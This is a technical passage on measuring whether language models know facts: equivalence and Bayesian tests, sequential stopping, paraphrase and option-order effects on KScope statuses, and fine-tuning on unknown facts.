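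### Testing whether two answers are nearly tied

A tester can use an equivalence test to show that two answers are about equally probable. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that counts as negligible. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, so the tester needs evidence to conclude that the answers are nearly tied and can't assume it by default.

The usual way to test for a near-tie is with a pair of one-sided tests. Suppose the tester treats Röntgen and Curie as nearly tied if Röntgen's share of the answers naming either is between 40% and 60%. The null hypothesis is that the share is 60% or more in one test, and 40% or less in the other. If both tests are significant at the 0.05 level, the data support a near-tie. This is approximately the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the share lies entirely between 40% and 60%.

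Combining this check with the ordinary test for a leader gives four possible results:

| Röntgen to Curie | 90% interval for Röntgen's share | Does it exclude 50%? | Is it within 40–60%? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 to 26 | 61–77% | Yes | No | Röntgen leads |
| 42 to 42 | 41–59% | No | Yes | Near-tie |
| 184 to 152 | 50.3–59% | Yes | Yes | Röntgen leads slightly |
| 46 to 38 | 46–64% | No | No | Undetermined |

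The last row is the example that KScope labels conflicting. The data are compatible with an exact tie, but also with a model that names Röntgen almost twice as often as Curie. "Undetermined" describes this better than "conflicting", but none of the schemes discussed so far has such a label. More answers, such as 184 for Röntgen and 152 for Curie, would show that Röntgen leads and that the lead is small.

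*NOLLI* (2026) gives a real example of differences that are detectable but small. The benchmark contains logic puzzles in Korean and English, and a conventional test found that four models scored differently in the two languages. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 percentage points, which is well within the ten-point equivalence margin. Equivalence tests therefore also supported treating the puzzles as about equally hard in both languages.

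*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) allows for an undetermined result. At a margin of five points, its tests found one configuration of GPT-5.3-chat equivalent to GPT-5.2 and rejected equivalence for GPT-4.1. The comparison with Opus 4.6 supported equivalence only at a margin of seven points, so the paper reports near-parity rather than a match.

Equivalence tests usually need large samples. With 84 answers and a range of 40–60%, only an exact 42:42 split would pass. For an 80% chance of confirming a true tie, the tester needs about 210 answers that name one of the two leaders, or about 860 if the range is 45–55%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) had the same problem with scores on the law school admission test. Its two-point margin was feasible with 1,037 questions but too narrow for an official test of 77 questions.

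The margin is a judgement, and a tester who chooses it after seeing the data can make almost any result look like a tie. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at five points because the gap between its stronger and weaker models was 30 to 48 points. A tester can instead report the narrowest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does when testing whether models can report on their own computation. For the split of 46 to 38, this margin is about 14 percentage points on either side of 50%.

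Most of these studies compare scores, and the last one concerns self-reports. None of them tests whether a model is tied between two answers to a factual question, but the calculation would be the same.

### Assigning a probability to each status

A Bayesian analysis can give a probability for each status instead of a single label. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible values of the model's probabilities, and updates it using the answers. With a uniform prior on Röntgen's share and a split of 46 to 38, the updated distribution is Beta(47, 39). This gives an 81% probability that Röntgen is the more likely answer and an 84% probability that his share is between 40% and 60%.

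With 184 to 152, the two figures are 96% and 97%. The additional answers strengthen both conclusions, whereas in KScope they change the status. A tester could also report the status as undetermined whenever no status reaches, say, 95%.

A uniform prior gives an exact 50:50 split a probability of zero because it spreads its probability over infinitely many values, and no amount of data can raise that. The tester can define the conflicting status as a range, as above, or reserve some of the prior probability for an exact tie. If half of the prior probability goes to the tie and the rest is uniform, the tie has a probability of 84% after a 46 to 38 split. It still has a probability of 76% after a 184 to 152 split, even though step 4 finds a leader in that case.

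The 76% probability of a tie after 184 to 152 depends heavily on the prior. It drops to 40% if the tester assumes that any lead would be small and spreads the half of the prior not assigned to an exact tie only over shares from 40% to 60%. Anyone who uses this version should report the prior and try more than one. Defining a near-tie as a range avoids having to decide beforehand how probable an exact tie is.

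The closest existing application is in self-consistency, which means asking a model the same question several times and using its most common answer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a rule called ASC, which starts from a uniform prior and stops sampling once the leading answer is sufficiently likely to be the model's most probable one. In KScope's terms, this is roughly the probability that the model's knowledge is consistent. *CGES* also calculates a probability for each candidate answer, but bases it on confidence scores, such as those derived from token probabilities. Both methods are designed to decide when to stop sampling and which answer to use, so neither distinguishes conflicting knowledge from absent knowledge.

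### Stopping before the hundredth answer

A tester might want to stop early if, for example, a model answers "Röntgen" in each of the first 20 of 100 planned responses. But running an ordinary test after every few answers and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate, because each test is another chance of a false positive. With ten evenly spaced tests, each two-sided at the 0.05 level, the tester would get a false positive about 19% of the time. With unlimited tests, the tester would eventually get a significant result even if the top two answers were equally likely.

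Some tests remain valid however often the tester looks. One kind works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fraction λ of the current total that the next answer will be "Röntgen" and not "Curie". The total is multiplied by 1 + λ after each "Röntgen" and by 1 − λ after each "Curie", and other answers leave it unchanged. After a answers of "Röntgen" and b of "Curie", the total is

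(1 + λ)^a (1 − λ)^b

If Röntgen is no more probable than Curie, the bets don't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the total then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the total reaches 20 and conclude that Röntgen is more probable than Curie.

With λ = 0.2, 17 consecutive answers of "Röntgen" are enough. This flexibility lowers power at a fixed sample size. After 84 answers, a split of 51 to 33 would pass step 4 but gives a total of only 6.9. A split of 54 to 30 is needed to reach 20, unless the total did so earlier. The best value of λ depends on the unknown size of the lead, so Ota and colleagues divide the initial unit among several values.

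Their procedure, CITE, tests whether an answer chosen in advance is the model's single most probable answer. It doesn't need a list of possible answers, so it suits free-form questions. An answer with probability u remains unseen after t responses with probability (1 − u)^t, the same quantity that gave the bounds for zero correct answers. CITE uses it to set an upper limit on the probability of any unseen answer. With an overall error rate of 5%, that limit is about 6.6% after 100 responses. CITE stops only when the chosen answer's probability is clearly above both the runner-up's probability and the limit for unseen answers.

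This would solve a problem with KScope's step 3. In the earlier example, the model answered "Röntgen" 60 times and gave 40 other names once each, which KScope's rules label "absent". CITE would confirm Röntgen as the most probable answer if the tester had chosen that name in advance. The tester can always choose the correct answer in advance, so CITE can test directly for consistent correct knowledge. To test for consistent wrong knowledge, the tester could use a separate first batch of responses to choose which wrong answer to test. Ota and colleagues stress that their guarantee does not cover whether the most probable answer is right.

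When two answers are exactly tied for most probable, a valid test should almost never stop, so the tester also needs to set a maximum number of responses. If the test reaches that maximum without a result, the label "undetermined" applies here too. *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (2021) mentions a different solution, accepting any answer whose probability is within a chosen tolerance of the highest. The test can then end, but it no longer shows that the accepted answer is the single most probable one.

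Researchers have used tests of this kind mainly to reduce computation in self-consistency. For example, *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) presents a test that certifies that the majority answer is the model's most probable answer. This test could be adapted to measure knowledge, because assigning KScope's consistent status requires determining whether a model has one most probable answer.

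Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, show that many answers to one prompt can certify only how the model responds to that prompt. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, by choosing an answer to each problem from a first batch and then checking whether it won a majority in new samples. The test confirmed a majority on 24% of the problems, although the average probability of the chosen answers across all problems was below one half. They propose treating each prompt as one observation. When every response costs the same, the most efficient design is again one response per wording, so a tester who wants to stop early should use a new paraphrase for each response.

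## Do different wordings and formats measure the same knowledge?

Asking each paraphrase only once keeps the answers independent but doesn't show how much they vary with the wording. Suppose a model is asked the Nobel question in 20 wordings, five times each. A model that is evenly split between Röntgen and Curie under every wording would name each of them about 50 times. So would a model that always names Röntgen under ten of the wordings and Curie under the other ten. KScope would normally give both models the same status.

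If a user repeats the question word for word, the variable model has an even chance of giving a different answer. The wording-dependent model would give the same answer every time, so the user would see no sign of a conflict.

To tell these cases apart, a tester can report how often two answers differ, separately for pairs from the same wording and pairs from different wordings:

| Model | Same wording, different answers | Different wordings, different answers |
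|---|---|---|
| Variable | About 50% | About 50% |
| Wording-dependent | 0% | 53% |

The last figure is slightly above 50% because 100 of the 190 pairs of wordings combine a "Röntgen" wording with a "Curie" one. One minus the ratio of the same-wording figure to the different-wordings figure is an estimate of the intraclass correlation.

Five responses per wording are enough for these averages, but too few to give each wording its own KScope status. Even if all five responses name Röntgen, G in step 3 is only 4.1, below the threshold of 5.73, so the status would be absent. Any other status requires at least eight responses, even if they are all the same.

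KScope can also assign a consistent status to a model whose answer depends on the wording. If a model always names Röntgen under 14 wordings and Curie under the other six, the pooled counts are 70 to 30 and KScope reports consistent correct knowledge. Yet every user who chose one of those six wordings would get a wrong answer.

### How often a paraphrase changes the result

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how wording affects 13 models' answers on two tests of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). The models answered each question in its original wording and in several paraphrases, with deterministic decoding, so each wording has a single answer. Other language models labelled each answer to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

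Average accuracy over all the wordings was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. But many individual questions changed label:

| Model and test | Accuracy on original wording | Accuracy by majority label | Original and majority labels differ | Conflicting labels across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
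| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |

Accuracy stays nearly the same because the changes cancel out. Some questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording get a wrong majority answer, and about as many change in the other direction.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and tested 34 models. Scores fell on the paraphrases, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. So a test with fixed wordings can still be useful for comparing models, even if it is a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact.

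Some changes of label are between a wrong answer and no attempt. On SimpleQA, the label changed on 21.8% of questions for Qwen-3 1.7B, but the model answered only 1.1% correctly in the original wording and 0.6% by majority label. At least 20 of the 21.8 percentage points must therefore be changes of this kind. Such changes affect what a user sees, but they aren't evidence that the model knows the answer under some wordings and not others.

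The share of questions with conflicting labels also depends on the number of wordings. If a model has an independent 95% chance of being right under each of nine wordings, its labels will conflict on 37% of the questions. This share rises with more wordings, even though the model is no less reliable.

Deterministic decoding can exaggerate the effect of wording too. If the probability of "Röntgen" is 51% under one wording and 49% under another, greedy decoding gives "Röntgen" for the first and "Curie" for the second. The variable model from the start of this section could then look wording-dependent. Sampling several responses to each wording would show that the answer distributions are almost the same.

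Faghih and colleagues also compared six Qwen-3 models of different sizes. The larger models gave more stable labels, and a long chain of reasoning before the answer further increased stability, though many labels still changed. KScope prompts the model to reason briefly, which may also reduce the effect of wording.

### Does one correct answer show knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues count a question towards a model's "latent capability" if the model answers it correctly under at least one wording. In some cases, this measure is about 30 percentage points higher than accuracy on the original wording. They attribute the difference to knowledge the model has but can't retrieve reliably. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely in free-form answers, because even someone who knows that the capital of France must be a city has thousands of cities to choose from.

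However, models don't guess evenly among thousands of candidates. As the "French" example for native languages showed, a common answer can be right surprisingly often. More wordings also give a model more chances to guess. If it guesses correctly with probability q under each of k wordings, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Chance of a correct guess under one wording | Chance of at least one correct answer under nine wordings |
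|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 33% | 97% |

A model that knew none of the answers but guessed correctly 5% of the time would thus have a gap of 32 percentage points between its accuracy on one wording and its supposed latent capability. Luck probably contributes less than this, because a model often makes the same guess under several wordings. But for questions with few plausible answers, one correct answer across nine wordings is weak evidence of knowledge.

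A fairer test would compare the paraphrases with the same number of attempts at the original wording, sampled at temperature 1. If rewording the question produces a correct answer more often than repeating it, the wording probably helps. The tester could also take each wording that produced a correct answer and sample it another 20 times. A guess with a 5% chance of being right would recur about once, while a correct answer that the wording reliably brings out would recur much more often.

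An experiment on using this latent knowledge gave mixed results. Faghih and colleagues had seven models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six models gave more correct answers and GPT-4o gave fewer, but several of the six also attempted more questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of all questions while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 is better evidence that paraphrasing helps, because its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its incorrect answers hardly changed.

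### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

If a paraphrase changes the question, different answers may both be right. For example, if a paraphrase of the Nobel question omits "first" and asks who received the Nobel Prize in physics, Röntgen, Curie and Einstein are all correct. A model could then look conflicted while giving only correct answers. A paraphrase can also hide a conflict by adding a clue. Asking which German physicist received the first prize would make a model less likely to answer Curie.

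Faghih and colleagues generated their paraphrases with GPT-4.1-mini, which they told to change the sentence structure or the tone but not the meaning. They then applied three filters:

- Fewer than 80% of the words could overlap with the original, relative to the shorter of the two texts.
- GPT-4.1-mini had to judge that the paraphrase asked for the same information under the same assumptions.
- A separate model trained to recognise when one text follows from another had to find that the original and the paraphrase each followed from the other.

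Checking that each wording implies the other is important, because a check in only one direction could accept the version without "first". Anyone who received the first physics prize also received a physics prize, but the reverse is not always true.

Five people also judged about 1,250 pairs of questions. Their judgements matched the automatic filters on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA. Even at these high rates of agreement, errors add up when each question has several paraphrases. If 7.6% of accepted paraphrases changed the meaning and the errors were independent, 47% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty version. At an error rate of 2%, the figure would be 15%.

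Stricter filtering reduced instability for the strongest models. When Faghih and colleagues required GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K paraphrases as well, the share of questions whose majority label differed from the original label changed as follows:

| Model | GPT-4.1-mini's approval only | GPT-5's approval as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.1% | 2.9% |
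| Llama-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That holds for the weaker models, but the stricter filter removed about half of the label changes for GPT-4.1-mini and about a third for GPT-4.1. These figures represent only 13 to 31 questions out of fewer than 1,000, and the stricter filter left slightly fewer paraphrases per question. Still, changes of meaning probably explain a larger share of the apparent instability in strong models, which make few other errors on these problems.

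Because KScope pools counts across paraphrases, some paraphrases can be faulty without changing the status. If a model always names Röntgen when a paraphrase keeps the meaning and Curie when it doesn't, eight faulty paraphrases out of 20 would give counts of 60 to 40, and the status would still be consistent correct. It would take nine for step 4 to report a conflict. When the lead is small, one faulty paraphrase can be enough to change the status. With counts of 52, 32 and 12, moving two answers from Röntgen to Curie changes it from consistent to conflicting.

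Xiao and colleagues don't report checking whether their paraphrases keep the meaning. A tester who repeats their procedure could leave out one paraphrase at a time to see whether the status depends on it. Someone who hasn't seen the model's answers should decide which paraphrases to discard. Someone who has seen them might be tempted to remove the wordings that produce unusual answers, which would make the model look more consistent than it is.

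### The order of the options

A model may favour an option because of its position in the list, which has no bearing on the question's meaning. This probably happened in Lunardi and colleagues' tests with the original questions. Their six weakest models all scored 22% on ARC-C, 25% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU and 27% on OpenBookQA. Each question had four options, so random guessing would give scores close to 25% on all four tests. The simplest explanation for the identical scores is that the six models nearly always chose the same position, which held the correct answer slightly more often in some tests than in others.

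Lunardi and colleagues kept the options in their original order, so a model that always chose the same position would give the same answer to every paraphrase and look perfectly consistent without using the question.

Option order can also change the status in KScope. Suppose a model knows nothing about the Nobel Prize but chooses the first option 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. In 100 responses, the expected counts are 60 for the first name and 20 for each of the others, so the status is "consistent correct" if Röntgen is always first and "consistent wrong" if Curie is. If the options were shuffled randomly before each response, the model would choose each name a third of the time on average, and the status would usually be "absent".

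Position can also change the status of a model that does know something. In the next table, a model prefers Röntgen to each of the other names by 4 to 1, but also prefers the first position to each of the others by 5 to 1. These preferences multiply, so with Curie first, Röntgen, Curie and Einstein have weights of 4, 5 and 1.

| Option in first position | Röntgen | Curie | Einstein | Typical KScope status with 100 responses |
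|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röntgen | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% | Consistent correct |
| Curie | 40% | 50% | 10% | Conflicting correct |
| Einstein | 40% | 10% | 50% | Conflicting correct |
| Each equally often | 57% | 21.5% | 21.5% | Consistent correct |

Shuffling the options spreads the effect of a position preference evenly over the answers but doesn't remove it, and this makes a real preference for one answer look weaker. A model that always chose the first option would seem to lack the knowledge after shuffling, even if it could name Röntgen when asked without options. A tester should therefore also count the answers by position, because an uneven count would show that the list format affects the model's choices.

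Xiao and colleagues varied which of the two cancer treatments each Hemonc question mentioned first "to reduce positional bias", but this doesn't change the order of the three options. They don't report shuffling the options in any of the four datasets, or where the correct answer appeared in the lists that GPT-4o helped to write. The statuses they assigned may therefore partly reflect the models' preference for certain positions, though reasoning before answering could weaken that preference.

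### Different tests of whether a model knows

Shuffling the options also affects methods that don't rely on counting repeated answers. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six methods of deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question:

| Method | When the model counts as knowing the answer |
|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of its answer is above a threshold |
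| Stated confidence | It states a probability of being right that is above a threshold |
| Trained classifier | A classifier predicts this from the model's internal states |
| Self-reflection | It judges its own answer to be true |
| More information | It answers "no" when asked whether it needs more information |
| None of the above | It doesn't choose an added "none of the above" option |

They applied each method to the same 1,000 MMLU questions, then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect knowledge: adding spaces or typos, shuffling the options, or adding a very easy solved example.

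Simple agreement between two runs can be misleading when a method nearly always reaches the same verdict. Suppose a method finds 50 unknown answers among 1,000 questions in each of two runs, but only 20 are the same. The runs agree on 94% of the questions, yet they share only 20 of the 80 questions that either run marked as unknown. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated two ratios:

IoU_known = |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|

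IoU_unknown = |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|

A₁ and A₂ are the sets of questions that the method marks as known in each run, and R₁ and R₂ are the sets it marks as unknown. Each ratio divides the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. In the example, the ratios are 920/980, or 0.94, and 20/80, or 0.25. The main consistency score is their harmonic mean, 0.39, which is closer to the lower ratio.

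Three models with seven or eight billion parameters had consistency scores between 0.27 and 0.79 when the options were shuffled. With the token-probability method, Mistral-7B scored 0.74 after spaces were added and 0.40 after shuffling. Larger models didn't always score higher, and with some methods a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored lower than much smaller models.

These scores concern the verdict that a model knows or doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the model gave the same answer in both runs, but their definition doesn't specify whether this means the same letter or the same text. The difference is crucial when options are shuffled, because the correct option always moved to a different letter. A model that always found it would never choose the same letter in both runs, while a model that always answered "B" would do so every time.

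Adding an easy solved example sometimes had an even larger effect. The consistency score of the "more information" method fell to 0.04 for Mistral-7B and 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the example, the model says that it needs no more information, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models copied this response on the real question. A method can also give consistent verdicts on whether a model knows the answer even when the answer itself changes. With the token-probability method, Mistral-7B's consistency score was 0.97, but the model gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions that both runs marked as known.

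The methods also disagreed with each other. For Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, some pairs of methods, including the trained classifier and "more information", gave the same verdict on only 7% of the questions. The "none of the above" and "more information" methods agreed more often, on between 62% and 89% of the questions in every setting.

An agreement of 7% can result from badly chosen thresholds as well as from methods that measure opposite things. If one method marks 95% of the answers as known and an unrelated method marks 5%, they will agree on only 9.5% of the questions by chance. Zhao and colleagues found thresholds as high as 0.98, which rejected almost every answer, and as low as 0.01, which accepted almost every answer. Replacing such extreme thresholds with 0.5 raised the stated-confidence method's consistency under shuffled options on HellaSwag from 0.05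 to 0.48. Comparing how two methods rank the questions before any threshold is applied would better show whether they measure the same thing.

### Free-form and multiple-choice answers

Asking each question with and without options is another way to exclude answers that depend on the format. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents respond to evidence that contradicts the underlying model's beliefs. To identify stable beliefs first, they asked each question once in free form and once as multiple choice, and accepted a belief only if both answers agreed and appeared among the options.

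| Model | Questions | Answers agree | Answers disagree or free-form answer not among the options | Free-form answer only | No answer in either format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 50% | 21% | 29% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 28% | 20% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 22% | 22% | 56% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 13,667 | 6% | 2% | 91% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

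Some answers fail this check without revealing a conflict. A model may decline to choose because its own answer isn't on the list, or give a free-form answer that the list doesn't include. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems more likely to reflect a problem with the prompts or the software that extracted the answers than a lack of knowledge. Without tools, the same model answered 648 of the 694 questions in a different set.

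Agreement between multiple-choice and free-form answers is useful evidence because the two formats have different weaknesses. A list of options can help a model recognise an answer that it would not produce unaided, or let it rule out the alternatives. A free-form question gives no such help and has no option positions to favour. But a single answer in each format can match by chance. If a model's free-form answer is among three shuffled options and the model picks an option by position without using the question, the two answers match one third of the time. The answers could also agree because both questions share a misleading wording.

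For more complex tasks, Sun and colleagues instead asked the model whether it stood by its answer. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that are hard to answer even with web searches, GPT-5 gave an answer without tools to 1,223 of 1,266 questions but stood by only 58, of which 51 were wrong. This suggests that GPT-5 had very few beliefs about these questions, most of them false, although counting its answers would suggest that it had a belief about nearly every question.

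The strict rule suits their purpose, because including an unstable belief would make it unclear what the evidence contradicts. It would be less suitable for estimating how much a model knows, since it excludes facts the model can give in only one format. For that estimate, a tester should report results for each format separately and how often the formats agree.

KScope could be extended to do this with few extra responses. Three options have six possible orders, so asking each of 20 paraphrases once in every order takes 120 responses, compared with 100 now. This gives six answers per wording and 20 per order, and each name appears in each position 40 times. The tester can then see whether the most frequently chosen name changes with the wording or the order. Repeating some of the combinations would show how much the answers vary when wording and order stay the same, and asking the question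 without options would show whether the model names the same person unaided.

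## Do the assigned statuses predict how a model behaves?

Calling a model's knowledge "conflicting" is useful only if the label helps predict the model's behavior beyond the hundred answers used to assign it. For example, a model with conflicting knowledge might be easier to correct than one that always gives the same wrong answer. Researchers have looked for such differences by adding text to the prompt, training the model further, and asking it to reason before answering.

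### Adding a text that contains the answer

Xiao and colleagues applied KScope to nine models, three each from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The supporting texts were research abstracts for the two medical datasets, Wikipedia pages for NQ and selected Wikipedia sentences for HotpotQA.

Without a text, most models had consistent correct knowledge more often than any other status. When their knowledge was conflicting, the mode set usually included the correct answer. Adding the text raised the share of consistent correct knowledge for every model and in every dataset, with the largest increase in HotpotQA and the smallest in Hemonc. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, both with and without the text. The text narrowed the gaps between sizes and between families.

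The text also made absent knowledge more common in some cases, such as Qwen-3B on PubMedQA and the Gemma models on NQ. Xiao and colleagues suggest that long texts confused the models, which then guessed at random. That may be right, but refusals and invalid responses also count as absent knowledge. Averaged over the nine models, the text slightly increased absent knowledge on PubMedQA and conflicting correct knowledge on Hemonc.

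The overall rise is good evidence that the models used the texts, but weaker evidence that the five statuses are useful, because a simple count of correct answers would probably have risen too. Every text supported the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether a misleading text would change a model's answers less when its knowledge is consistent than when it is conflicting.

### How many statuses would change anyway?

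Xiao and colleagues also chart how many questions moved from one status to another when they added the text. These movements are harder to interpret because the tests can give different results even when the model and prompt are unchanged.

Suppose a model's true probabilities give an average split of 54 to 30 between Röntgen, the correct answer, and Curie. As calculated earlier, step 4 finds Röntgen ahead 79% of the time and reports a conflict the other 21%. If a tester collects a second set of answers without adding any text, 79% of the questions like this one that first counted as conflicting would now count as consistent correct. A tester who had added a text before the second run might attribute all of these improvements to the text.

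The total for each status is more reliable than the number of questions that moved between statuses. Out of 100 such questions, about 17 would move from conflicting to consistent correct between the two runs, and about 17 would move the other way. The share of each status would stay the same on average, so random error can't explain why consistent correct knowledge became more common across all nine models. But it can exaggerate how often the text seemed to correct questions that started with a particular status.

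A no-change repeat would measure this effect, but Xiao and colleagues don't report one. The tester would need three sets of answers to each question:

- The first set, without the text, assigns the initial status.
- The second set, also without the text, shows how many statuses change anyway.
- The third set, with the text, shows how many change when the text is present.

For questions with a given initial status, the effect of the text is the difference between the second and third sets. If 30% of the conflicting questions became consistent correct with the text and 16% did so without it, the effect would be 14 percentage points. The second and third sets should use the same paraphrases, so that a difference in wording isn't mistaken for an effect of the text. A few hundred questions per dataset would be enough for a useful estimate.

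Sun and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring the model's free-form and multiple-choice answers to agree, which removes many unstable answers before they give the model any evidence.

### What makes a text effective

To find out which texts led to consistent correct knowledge, Xiao and colleagues measured eleven features:

| Category | Features |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | Length, readability, number of different tokens |
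| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the question, and three measures of how many two-word sequences the text and question share |
| Familiarity | Perplexity and entropy of the question, and perplexity and entropy of the text |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. A separate logistic regression for each combination of dataset, model and initial status estimated the probability of success from the features. The features were then ranked by how often they were among the five most important. Text length and entropy ranked high for every initial status.

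The feature rankings for consistent wrong knowledge differed most from those for the other statuses, with relatively low correlations, and no feature stood out as clearly. Xiao and colleagues conclude that correcting a consistent wrong answer may require a different kind of text.

Another possible explanation is that the regressions for consistent wrong knowledge picked up mostly noise. In that case, each feature would land in the top five about 45% of the time (5/11), and none would stand out. The comparison between rankings also has little statistical power, because with eleven features a correlation must reach roughly 0.8 to be significant at the corrected level of 0.005.

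Xiao and colleagues left out combinations with fewer than 50 questions, or with fewer than ten successes or ten failures. They also discarded every regression that did no better than always predicting the more common outcome. Some of these cases were very one-sided, such as Gemma-9B on HotpotQA, where nearly 99% of the questions that started as consistent correct stayed that way. The results therefore describe only the cases in which the features seemed to predict the outcome.

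Even the regressions that remained may not have predicted much, because the baseline was easy to beat. The measure was macro-F1, which averages a score for predicting successes and a score for predicting failures. Suppose 90% of the texts succeed. The baseline, which always predicts success, scores 0.95 and 0, averaging 0.47. Predicting success at random 90% of the time scores about 0.90 and 0.10, averaging 0.50. Random predictions would pass the filter even though they use none of the features. A fairer baseline would be the same regression fitted to shuffled outcomes.

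### Rewriting the text

Xiao and colleagues then tried to make the texts more effective. They tested Llama-8B, Qwen-14B and GPT-4o, which was not in the earlier analysis, with four changes:

| Change | Effect on the rate of consistent correct knowledge |
|---|---|
| Plain summary | Lower for every initial status |
| Constrained summary, which had to be shorter but keep all the facts and the question's own words | Higher for every initial status except consistent wrong |
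| Information about the source | More effective than the constrained summary when knowledge was consistent wrong |
| Constrained summary with information about the source | Higher by 4.3 percentage points on average |

This is the best evidence in the study that the statuses are useful, because models responded differently when they had consistent wrong knowledge than they did under the other statuses. Random changes of status also matter less here, since they affect the original and rewritten texts alike.

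The reasons for the gains are less clear. The plain-summary instructions did not ask GPT-4o to keep every fact, so some of those summaries may have lost the answer. The source information came with a request to prioritise the text over the model's "own internal memory", and that request alone may have led models to drop a wrong answer. Testing the request and the source information separately would show whether it did.

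All ten models in the study date from 2024. Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4o only to test the rewritten texts. There doesn't appear to be a published KScope study of newer models, so the proportions in this study may not hold for current ones.

### Training on facts that a model doesn't know

In an older experiment that tested a different prediction, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) used SliCK to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to follow instructions, but the examples may also contain facts that are new to the model. Some researchers suspected that training on new facts teaches a model to state things it has no basis for.

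Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different proportions of Unknown facts. They tested it on other questions, which it could answer only from what it already knew. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, the Unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and its accuracy fell more when the set contained more Unknown examples.

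A simple linear formula described test accuracy, in per cent, fairly well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half of the training set is Unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about four percentage points. For such a set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of facts that were not in the training data, so learning where one place is located could make the model worse at naming the founder of something else.

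Next, Gekhman and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on a single category each:

| Training examples | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 passes | MaybeKnown test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
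| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% |

After 50 passes through Unknown examples, the model got nearly half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. Training on MaybeKnown facts worked best overall. Compared with training on HighlyKnown facts, it gave much better results on other MaybeKnown facts and almost equally good results on HighlyKnown ones. Detecting this difference required dividing known facts into more than one category. Examples that the model sometimes gets wrong may teach it to retrieve facts that it can't yet retrieve reliably.

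The labels also predicted which questions the model would answer correctly after training. With early stopping, accuracy was 95–99% on HighlyKnown questions, 53–70% on MaybeKnown, 7–14% on WeaklyKnown and below 2% on Unknown, whichever set the model had trained on. The labels were assigned before training, so this is a real prediction, but a modest one, because the test used the same kind of question and the same scoring.

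Replacing the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. When half of the training set was Unknown, the model was correct on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both with early stopping and after 50 passes. But with early stopping it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it answered 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% without the replacement.

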